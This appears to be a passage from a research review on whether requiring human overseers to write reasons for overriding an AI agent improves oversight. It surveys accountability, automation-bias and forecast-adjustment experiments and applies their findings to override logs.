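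No court or similar body reviews an ordinary override log. Its reader may be the overseer's manager, who wants the queue cleared, or the engineers who built the agent and would rather hear that the agent was right. An agent that receives the reason cannot make the overseer decide again. There is also usually nobody to bring an appeal. Nobody outside the company will complain because a developer kept a folder, and a customer whose payment an overseer blocked may never learn that a person was involved.

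Mashaw points out that people who would benefit if a regulator acted against someone else generally can't get a court to review its refusal to act, so they have no right to its reasons. A factory owner can demand reasons for a penalty, but neighbours who breathe the smoke often can't demand reasons when the regulator decides not to penalise the factory. Requiring reasons for overriding an AI agent, but not for accepting its output, leaves a similar gap because people harmed by an error the overseer missed have no reasons to challenge.

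Even a reviewer with full authority can't fix every bad decision by sending it back. If she thinks the developer was wrong to protect the folder, she can have the agent delete it later. But if the developer had let the agent delete the only copy of a database, reconsidering the decision would not restore the data. Wrongful overrides are therefore much easier to correct than missed errors, and if reviewers only ever send back overrides, overseers will learn to let more of the agent's actions through.

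## Does having to justify a decision make it better?

Psychologists have been testing a prediction similar to the lawyers' since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, they tell some participants that they will have to explain their judgements to somebody, and promise the others that their answers will stay anonymous. They call the first group accountable. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) point out in *An accountability account* that people need not actually be evaluated, as long as they believe they might be.

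These experiments test whether people think harder when they expect to justify themselves, which is the hope behind requiring written reasons. They don't test a reason box directly, because most participants expected an interview or a conversation.

### When people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that accountability could reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People were most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience that

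- held views they didn't know,
- wanted an accurate judgement,
- cared about how they reached it more than about any particular result,
- knew the subject reasonably well, and
- had a legitimate reason for asking.

Not knowing the audience's views matters because people tend to look for the easiest way to win approval. They can just agree with an audience whose views they know, but otherwise they have to work out what a sensible critic might object to, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), he contrasted this with the way people "hunker down" when they have already decided and must defend the decision.

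Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these ideas by asking 325 participants for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The experimenters described this other participant as liberal or conservative, or said nothing about their views. Some people wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and others afterwards. Coders scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. People who recognised only one side of the question scored 1, and those who recognised two competing considerations without connecting them scored 3.

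| Participants expected to justify their views to | Complexity if they wrote before taking a position | Complexity if they wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote first, those who knew nothing about their partner's views had the most complex thoughts. Even so, their average score was only about 2, so many of them still didn't clearly recognise two sides. The score measures how many sides people considered, not whether they were right, and capital punishment has no agreed correct answer to check their views against.

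People who knew their partner's politics shifted their stated views towards their partner's. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal partner averaged 5.49 and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37. They shifted only if they had written down their thoughts first, so it doesn't look like simple flattery. Tetlock and colleagues think these participants tried to see the issues as their partner would and adopted some of that view themselves. An overseer who knows that her manager trusts the agent could likewise come to trust it sincerely.

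Overseers who fill in an override box go through the same steps as the participants in the right-hand column, who knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, took a position, and then wrote down their thoughts. Those participants wrote simpler thoughts than the anonymous group because they concentrated on why they were right. The experiment can't show how carefully they had thought before committing themselves, so we don't know whether the advance warning improved their positions. It does suggest that an override log will contain many arguments for the overrides and few of the overseers' doubts.

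Professionals conform to their audiences too. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with account managers, researchers and creative staff from several real agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* gives the example of performance reviews, where managers who have to face the staff they are rating often rate them too generously.

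The evidence that accountability makes people stick to earlier decisions is weaker. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, people were most likely to commit resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Simonson and Staw found something similar in 1992, but Sluga cites a later failed attempt to replicate their result.

### More thought about the wrong things

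Accountability may not improve people's judgment, even if it makes them think harder. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. The experimenters told them that the university average was about 3.0 and that they should give that figure if they had no useful information. Accountable and anonymous participants who knew only the study hours made similar predictions, about 0.6 of a point above or below the average.

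Other participants also read details that an earlier group of students had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. After reading these details, the anonymous participants predicted grades only about 0.32 from the average, and the accountable ones came within 0.11 of it, almost ignoring the one fact that mattered. A second task, about whether a therapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, produced the same pattern.

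The participants' notes show how this happened. One person took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and so had poor grades. Another thought that playing sport showed he had energy and so had good grades. Accountable participants also responded more strongly to relevant extra information, such as whether Robert enjoyed his courses. They used more information of both kinds, but Tetlock and Boettger thought they were no better at judging which information was useful.

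An agent that asks to delete a folder may show the folder's size, age and file names, along with a paragraph of explanation. An overseer who expects questions about her decision could treat all these details as significant and become less sure about the finance report she remembered immediately.

Giving reasons can also lead people away from a good judgement that they find hard to put into words. For *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed with the experts fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons chose university courses that matched expert opinion less well. Wilson and Schooler argue that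 people seize on reasons that are easy to state and then adjust their preferences to fit them. Sluga describes a related result by Eskenazi, in which participants who had to account for their thinking did worse on word puzzles that call for sudden insight.

Judging jam is very different from overseeing a production database, but an experienced engineer may also sense that a command is wrong before she can say why. If she feels that "this looks wrong" isn't an adequate explanation, she may talk herself out of a correct override.

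### Should people answer for their method or their results?

Many psychologists favour process accountability, where people must explain how they decided, over outcome accountability, where they answer for the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviewed the laboratory comparisons and found that most supported this view. For example, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others and say how probable it was that their answers were right. The probabilities given by those who expected to explain their method were closer to how often they were right than the probabilities given by those who answered for accuracy. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without advice on how to do it.

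They also suggested that answering for results is more stressful, but Sluga knew of only one experiment that had measured stress under both kinds of accountability, and the levels were about the same. Process accountability also didn't make people more selective about evidence. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) note that participants in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's research used more relevant information but also more irrelevant information, much as Tetlock and Boettger's participants did.

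The benefit seems to depend on the task. De Langhe and co-authors (2011) had people learn to make predictions from several clues. Having to justify how they reached their judgements (process accountability) improved those judgements when people could weigh each clue and add up the results. It didn't help when the best method was to remember similar cases from earlier in the experiment. Overseeing an agent can involve either kind of judgement. Checking a payment against the supplier's contract, the budget and the approval limits mostly means weighing clues, while an engineer who recognises a command that caused an outage last spring is relying on memory.

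Sluga repeated the task in which process accountability had helped and found an improvement about half as large, with equivocal statistical evidence. People who answered for their process seemed to understand the task better and may have taken longer over it. But their confidence was no better calibrated than that of people who answered for results, so Sluga didn't reproduce the advantage that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had reported.

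Hoffmann and colleagues found that having to justify judgements didn't make people more accurate. They ran one experiment with a task that favoured memory and another with a task that favoured weighing clues, and required participants to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. Participants were less confident on those trials but didn't change their strategy. An overseer who becomes less confident without becoming more accurate may be as likely to drop a correct override as a mistaken one.

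Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory comparisons were fair. Participants who had to justify their process usually did not know what the experimenter considered a good process, so they had to think for themselves. Employees usually know which procedure their organisation approves of, and can follow it even when it is bad. The experimenters may also have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. Interviewing participants about their thinking suggests that the researcher values it, whereas participants who were judged on results sometimes got only a cash bonus for accuracy.

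### A forecasting tournament

The largest experiment favours outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. After giving everyone the same training, the researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their method, their accuracy (outcome accountability) or both equally.

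Forecasters in the process group earned half of their score for habits that were associated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. Trained forecasters outside the experiment determined the other half by rating the group's written justifications. The process group is especially relevant to override logs because its members knew that people would read and grade their reasons.

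The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and measured the error with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The gap between the outcome and process groups tended to widen as the tournament went on, which a one-hour laboratory session could not have shown. Among individual forecasters, the mixed group did about as well as the outcome group, and the process group did only slightly worse.

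Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters with no accountability scored 0.411, far worse than any other group. This comparison is less reliable because they recruited those forecasters separately and gave them no training, and they acknowledge that the groups were poorly matched. Lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, though, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for their accuracy did as well as trained ones.

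People who earned points for their reasons wrote more persuasive ones. Readers changed their forecasts after seeing 10.6% of the process group's comments, 9.9% of the mixed group's and 8.2% of the outcome group's. Most of these changes were improvements, and their average size was the same for all three groups' comments. Process accountability therefore helped readers more often, but the people held to it forecast less accurately. A manager who judges overseers by the quality of their written reasons could easily promote better writers over people who catch more errors.

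These results fit Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than they first appear to. The ideal audience in their account cares about both accuracy and process, but Chang and colleagues told the process group that accuracy wouldn't count towards its score. The mixed group's conditions were closer to the ideal, and it combined good forecasts with persuasive reasons.

Unlike overseers, the forecasters also learned how every question turned out. If the developer lets the agent delete the folder, she may soon hear from the finance team. If she refuses, she may never find out whether deleting it would have been harmless. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe the same difficulty for intelligence analysts. A correct warning can look like a false alarm because somebody acted on it in time, and some people still argue over whether this happened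 with the millennium bug. Analysts may also overstate a threat on purpose because underestimating it would be much worse. An overseer who blocks doubtful deletions for that reason would look bad to a manager who counted only the overrides that proved unnecessary.

People can game accountability for either outcomes or process. Tetlock and Mellers recall that division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they shifted the timing of shipments to produce the increases. People who answer for their process may put their effort into looking rigorous, and may end up following the procedure only as a formality.

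### Do the findings apply to professionals?

Most of this evidence comes from students in laboratories. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* cites a systematic review by Aleksovska and co-authors (2019), in which about 83% of the studies took place in a laboratory and 73% used students. The effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals. The most common finding was that accountable people took longer to decide, which suggests more effort but doesn't show that their decisions were better. An overseer with two hundred prompts to review may not have time to take longer over each one.

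Workplace research is no clearer. Hall and colleagues reviewed 57 empirical articles on accountability in organisations published since 1998 and found mixed results. They also cite other research linking accountability to both higher job satisfaction and more tension at work.

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* also reports new experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt organisation and judged how likely it was that its chief executive had mismanaged it. Some were told in the instructions that others would assess their judgement. This made no difference in the first two samples, 86 students and 77 professional regulators, apparently because many people overlooked the notice. For a third sample of 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers made the warning much stronger, so that those who received it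 expected to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors.

In this third sample, accountable participants recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes about it, but they were no more likely to connect the two sides in a single argument. The sample was small, and the researchers had strengthened the warning after a weaker one failed. The case also had no correct verdict, so they measured how well people remembered the evidence instead of whether they decided correctly. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that accountability can make professionals more careful, and the accountability here came from expecting to face other people.

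### Holding an override box up to the conditions

The developer's "Reason for refusal" box meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions unless the organisation does more than install it.

Once the developer has seen the box, she knows before she decides that a refusal will need a reason. But participants in the experiments had to justify whatever position they took, whereas she can avoid giving a reason by clicking Yes. And since she writes her reason after clicking No, she is likely to spend her effort defending that choice.

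She can probably guess the reader's views. A company that bought an agent to save time presumably wants her to let it work, and a form that requires reasons only for refusals suggests the same. If the log goes to a security team, she may assume the team prefers refusals, and refuse too much. Either way, she can please the reader without thinking hard about the folder.

Whether the reader wants accuracy depends on their job. An auditor, for example, may only check that every box contains some text. To show an interest in accuracy, somebody would have to check whether the finance report really used the folder, and also check some of the actions she approved.

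The heading on the box at least prompts the overseer to explain how she decided, which suits readers interested in her process. But the prompt makes little difference if managers read the log only after an accident, because overseers will then write whatever protects them.

To judge the reason, a reader would need to know what the agent proposed, what the developer could see at the time and what the folder was for. A manager without that knowledge can't tell a sound reason from a confident guess. If only the agent receives the reason, it has the details of the command but may be unable to check a claim about the finance team.

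The developer also has to believe that the organisation has a legitimate reason for asking, and the wording may matter here. Patil and colleagues suggest that a change as small as replacing "you will be required to explain" with "we ask that you explain" can affect how people respond. If the box said that engineers use the answers to correct the agent, she would have a reason to write something useful. If it appears without explanation, and only when she disagrees with the agent, she may conclude that the company doesn't trust her judgement.

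All of these conditions require an audience. If the developer finds out that nobody reads the log, she is no longer accountable to anyone, but she still has to fill in the box every time she refuses.

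## Does being held accountable help people catch a machine's errors?

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied what happened when aircraft got computers that monitored the instruments and told pilots what to do. The computers were usually right, but they led people to make new kinds of errors. In *Automation*, a report on five of these studies, Skitka distinguishes two. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction from the computer without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the computer didn't report it.

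Skitka measured both with a simplified flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to stay on target, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched for gauges that strayed into the red. Half also had an automated aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right.

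The aid gave six wrong instructions, and on average students obeyed 3.92 of them. Almost a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none. The aid also failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Students with the aid made these errors even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They responded correctly to more events overall than the unaided students (88.7 against 83.7), so the aid was worth having despite the new errors.

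When an overseer approves an agent's wrong action, she makes a commission error. Omission errors are harder to address with any kind of form, because an agent that fails to notice a problem doesn't ask permission, so the overseer never sees a form to fill in.

To find out why people in the simulator obeyed an aid that a perfectly reliable gauge contradicted, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The scenario also stated how reliable each source was. The students generally went with the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably not looked at their gauges, rather than looking and then discounting them. This is encouraging for requiring written reasons, because an overseer who has to write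 why she agrees with the agent may at least look at the other evidence.

### Answering for the right thing

In the simulator study, students who felt more strongly that the aid relieved them of responsibility also tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). If people hand over responsibility along with the work, making them answer for the results might reverse this tendency. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested this remedy on two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

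Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared several kinds of accountability. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. Having to answer for something narrower, such as speed or tracking the target, didn't have that effect. Many overseers are held to a narrow measure like this without anyone intending it. If a manager mainly asks why the queue is so long, the overseer is accountable for speed, even if a form requires written reasons for overrides.

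Professional pilots responded less to being held accountable. Mosier and co-authors had airline pilots fly scenarios in a simulator with a computerised cockpit, and imposed accountability on some of them. This made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for what they do. Afterwards the researchers noticed that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot may do both.

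The same pilots tended to "remember" warning signs they would have expected to see but that the simulator never showed them. An overseer could make the same honest mistake in an override log, especially if she writes her reason some time after the event. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasons are plausible wouldn't notice the mistake.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found more sign of a benefit. In their study, 52 students identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat scene, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. With so few people spread over four conditions, the result is suggestive at best. It fits the idea that accountability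 matters most when the machine is often wrong, but most organisations wouldn't deploy an agent that was wrong 40% of the time.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability and automation, the one from 2000 and Shah and Bliss's, though he seems to have missed the research on pilots. He noted that in earlier work a researcher had posed as an authority figure and stayed for the experiment, which seldom happens in an office, and that nobody knew how long the effects last. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner, and half expected an interview afterwards. With no authority figure present, the groups still differed in how much they shared and in how they and their partner scored. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*,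 which describes an experiment of the same size and kind, reports that accountable participants shared more and took more time. Neither experiment measured whether people caught errors.

### Warnings, prompts and pressure

Organisations often just tell people to check the machine, which is easier than holding them accountable. Skitka's second simulator study tested this approach with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. In training, one group was told they could verify the aid's instructions and another was told they must. For half of all participants, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every instruction. Neither the order nor the prompt reduced commission errors, and having a second crew member made no difference.

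Students followed fewer wrong instructions after training that explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described both kinds of error and told them how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. The "Verify" prompt did not reduce commission errors, even though it appeared every time. Students could ignore it, much as an overseer can fill in a reason box with a stock phrase.

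Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found a similar contrast in recruitment. Their participants chose between job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that made mistakes. Some received only general information about the dashboard, some were also told that it could make errors, and others were told that they were responsible for the decision. Those warned about errors checked the underlying data more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly tended to pick more suitable applicants. To the researchers' surprise, telling people that they were responsible didn't increase checking.

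*Check the box!* distinguishes accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision, from responsibility, which it links more to the duty of getting a task done. The recruiters learned that the decision was theirs, but Kupfer and colleagues didn't test the effect of also requiring them to defend it to somebody.

Newer work also supports telling people about the machine's faults. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), researchers told one group how often an AI system was wrong, told another how often it was right, and gave a third no figure. Warning people about errors made them less likely to take on the system's bias. An override log could supply such warnings. If entries from the developer's colleagues show that the agent often misjudges which folders are still in use, the engineers can tell her, and she can check deletions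 more carefully than other requests.

Financial incentives are a cruder way to hold people accountable for results. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment that tested three of them: a bonus for correct answers, a deduction for wrong ones, and a bonus for correct answers within a time limit. Depending on the conditions, the pressure made people either better or worse at following AI advice when they should. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, addresses the question more directly by varying whether people are accountable for an AI tool's errors. It runs until December 2027.

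### What experts let through

Trained professionals make these mistakes too, even very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real clinical tools may be wrong less often than the suggestions in this experiment.

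Experts may also correct some kinds of error more readily than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that carried a deliberately wrong score. The researchers varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. They then measured how far the experts' revised marks were from an objective rating. When the score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger with the AI label than with the human one. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

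This seems to happen partly because experts who saw a harsh AI score credited the algorithm with more ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues estimate that these beliefs account for over half of the effect. So here, too, people corrected the machine less when they saw it as responsible. An organisation that tested its overseers only with over-generous decisions, such as payments the agent should have refused, could miss the problem entirely. Its seeded errors also need to include claims that the agent wrongly turned down.

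Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showed that people can be bad at choosing which advice to override. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. An AI system advised them each time and was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two thirds of those overrides (20.8 of the 30.5 percentage points) rejected advice that was correct.

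The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who overrode it at random would have rejected correct advice in 75% of their overrides. These participants did only slightly better. Both groups would have made more correct decisions by always agreeing with the AI. Those who saw only its verdict were right 61.8% of the time, and those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for each, were right 66.9% of the time.

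The extra information helped only because people agreed with the AI more often. They accepted more of its correct advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but overrode less of its wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Because the AI was right three times out of four, agreeing with it more often led to more correct decisions. That does not necessarily mean less harm, since accepting wrong advice may do more harm than rejecting correct advice.

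None of these car buyers had to give reasons for their decisions. If having to justify only their overrides had discouraged them from overriding, their accuracy would probably have gone up, for the same reason that it went up with explanations.

### Deciding before the machine does

Another way to keep people from relying too heavily on a machine is to withhold its answer until they have their own. Zana Buçinca and co-authors (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's advice on 199 people. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong recommendations less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

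A later test supports having people decide before they see an AI's advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* used a task modelled on RisCanvi, an automated system used in Spain's justice system. In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged whether defendants were guilty after receiving wrong advice from what they believed was an AI. The advice made them less accurate, particularly if they saw it before making their own judgement. The participants were members of the public, not prison or court officials. The experiment was also about resisting bad advice, so it doesn't show how much good advice people would ignore after making up their minds, and people do tend to defend a position they have taken.

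Deciding first suits some kinds of oversight much better than others. A benefits officer can read a claim and reach a view before opening the agent's proposal, so any disagreement shows up without her having to point it out. A developer can't do the same with a command she didn't expect, because she has nothing to judge until the agent proposes it.

### Writing a reason for every Yes and every No

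*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, published September 2026) comes closest to testing a reason requirement directly. The experiment took place during a data science class at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal, which the researchers sent to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Each student got back eight suggestions for improving the draft and decided which ones the AI should carry out.

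Four of the suggestions were sound and four were deliberately bad. One bad suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fake references. Another recommended an irrelevant source of data, a third drew a conclusion that didn't follow from the possible results, and the last gave a structure that was wrong for a proposal. The researchers checked a tenth of the responses and found that almost all the suggestions had turned out as planned.

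In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only clicked, and their acceptance rate was lower for all four kinds of flaw. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for those who only clicked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

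Reasons therefore did more than make these students more suspicious. Signal detection measures show this more clearly and allow a rough comparison with the car buyers. The values below are calculated from each group's average rates.

| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Ability (*d′*) | Position of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices, AI verdict only | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
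| Car prices, separate verdicts and explanations | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Student proposals, no reasons | 35% | 19% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Student proposals, written reasons | 59% | 14% | 1.31 | 0.43 |

The car buyers mostly became more willing to agree with the AI when it gave explanations, whereas the students who had to explain their own decisions got much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones and became slightly more inclined to reject suggestions overall. The tasks and people were different, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight. But the contrast is large, and it is the best evidence so far that writing reasons can make people scrutinize suggestions more.

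The benefit may have come from slowing down. Tao and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of writing from that of the time and effort it takes. Among students who didn't accept everything, the typical student took about two minutes to make the eight decisions without reasons and five minutes with them. At those speeds, an overseer with two hundred prompts would need about 50 minutes without reasons and two hours with them. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that something was wrong with the suggestions. That can't fully explain the benefit, since a general hint should have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too.

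Making people click separately on each suggestion doesn't seem to have been enough to stop them from accepting everything. A third group first saw a choice between accepting all the suggestions, none or some, as in many commercial writing tools, and 32% accepted all. Among students who had to click on each suggestion, 31% still accepted all eight. With written reasons the figure fell to 16%, though the difference from the clicking group narrowly missed statistical significance.

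The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions commonly wrote things like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some gave "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion they turned down. Many also made the right decision for the wrong reason. Only 14 of those who rejected the made-up theory said anything was factually wrong with it. Another 18 objected only that it was irrelevant or went against their argument, which could also be true of a real theory. An engineer reading those 18 reasons would conclude that the AI had misunderstood the assignment, and wouldn't learn that it was inventing sources.

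So the requirement improved decisions more than it improved the record. Nobody graded the exercise and the responses were anonymous, although students knew that a class discussion would follow. The conditions that Lerner and Tetlock set out for useful accountability were mostly missing, which suggests that having to write down a reason can help even if the writer doesn't expect to defend it. But several of the students who spotted the invented theory already knew something about theories of learning, and Tao and colleagues worry that the rule mainly benefits well-prepared people.

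For overseeing agents, the artificial error rate is a more serious limitation. Half of the suggestions were flawed, so a student who looked carefully would soon find an error and have grounds to keep looking. An overseer may approve a hundred good actions before seeing a bad one. The students also gave reasons for only eight decisions, in a single session. Nobody knows whether they would have stayed as careful for a month, or whether they would have started writing "worth adding" for every decision. The researchers also didn't assess whether the final proposals were any better.

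Earlier evidence from teaching is even harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues knew of only one previous study of such a requirement in writing education, by Alshehri and co-authors (2026). Students in that study kept logs of the AI output they used and why they accepted or rejected it. Their writing became more fluent, but they also received systematic teaching on how to work with AI, so the logs may not have caused the improvement.

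Tao and colleagues' rule applied whether students accepted or rejected a suggestion. The improvement came from students catching flawed suggestions they would otherwise have accepted, and a box like the developer's, which opens only for overrides, would never have opened for those.

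## What happened in trials that required a reason for departing from a recommendation?

In trials, forecasters and doctors had to give a reason only when they departed from a default, as under the developer's requirement. These trials are the closest thing to a test of her box, although none of the defaults came from an AI agent.

### Changing a sales forecast

A company that supplies supermarkets has to predict how much of each product they will order next month. Software usually makes a first forecast from the pattern of past sales, and an employee can then change it. The employee may know that a supermarket is about to run a promotion that the software hasn't taken into account, just as the developer knew about the finance report.

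Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain, whose staff adjusted 75% of them on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because people want good information before they risk a conspicuous change. Small ones achieved little and sometimes reduced accuracy, and some seemed intended to show that the forecasters were still doing their job. Forecasters also came up with explanations for every swing in a sales graph, including the random ones, so requiring a reason wouldn't necessarily stop a bad change.

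Telling people that their changes are harmful does little to stop them. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 21 managers adjusted 99.7% of 8,411 sales forecasts for medicines. After they were told about the damage, they still adjusted 98.4%.

*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) tested three ways to help people make better use of statistical forecasts. In the first, the statistical forecast stood unless forecasters explicitly asked to change it. In the second, they had to record a reason for changing it. In the third, they entered the size of their adjustment instead of a new forecast. Both the explicit request and the recorded reason led people to make better use of the statistical forecasts and become more accurate. Entering the size of the adjustment worked less well.

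Requiring a reason had a large effect in a trial of 48 people described by Armstrong and colleagues. People without specific instructions adjusted 85% of the statistical forecasts, and their median error was 10%. When people had to justify each adjustment by picking a reason from a preset list, they adjusted only 35% of the forecasts, and their median error was 3.6%. Even then, the adjusted forecasts were less accurate than the statistical ones.

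*Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011), a later paper on the design of forecasting software, reports that requiring a reason reduced unnecessary adjustments without making people less likely to make beneficial ones. If overseers responded the same way, they would make fewer wrongful overrides without missing more errors.

But the forecasters had an easier job than most overseers. At first they changed forecasts very readily, and the changes worth making probably stood out. A promotion is a definite event with a large effect on sales, while a tweak may rest on little more than a feeling about a graph. A small obstacle can therefore prevent many tweaks without preventing the important changes. It would do more harm where good and bad overrides look alike, as they often will when an agent makes a subtle mistake.

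### Was it the reason or the extra step?

Some of the benefit of requiring a reason, and perhaps most of it, could have come from pausing before making a change, or from the statistical forecast standing unless the forecaster acted. People also improved when they only had to request a change, and Goodwin and colleagues note that just having to answer the question "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary adjustments. A forecaster who must give a reason for a change is, in effect, also requesting it.

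Picking a reason from a list also takes very little thought. The list may have helped by reminding people what a good reason was, but the experiment can't show that composing a reason in one's own words improves judgement. If pausing was enough to improve decisions, an organisation could get much of the same benefit from a confirmation question, though it would have no record of people's reasons.

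But confirmation questions don't always work. For the 2011 paper, Goodwin and colleagues had 130 business students in Sydney forecast a product's demand over 41 months. Nine months had a promotion, and in another seven the students saw only rumours or managers' speculation. One group could adjust the statistical forecast freely. For a second group, the software blocked small adjustments and displayed a message that changes were allowed only for major factors. A third group received advice when they departed from the researchers' recommended approach. For example, if they tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, the software displayed a message asking whether they were sure and warning that the change would probably reduce accuracy.

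The table shows how far the forecasts were from the underlying level of demand, as an average percentage error.

| Type of month | Statistical forecast left alone | Free to adjust | Small adjustments banned | Advice on when to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| Rumour | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Promotion | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |

In ordinary and rumour months, the students' adjustments made the statistical forecast less accurate. In promotion months, the students had information that the forecast didn't include, and those who could adjust it freely made it considerably more accurate.

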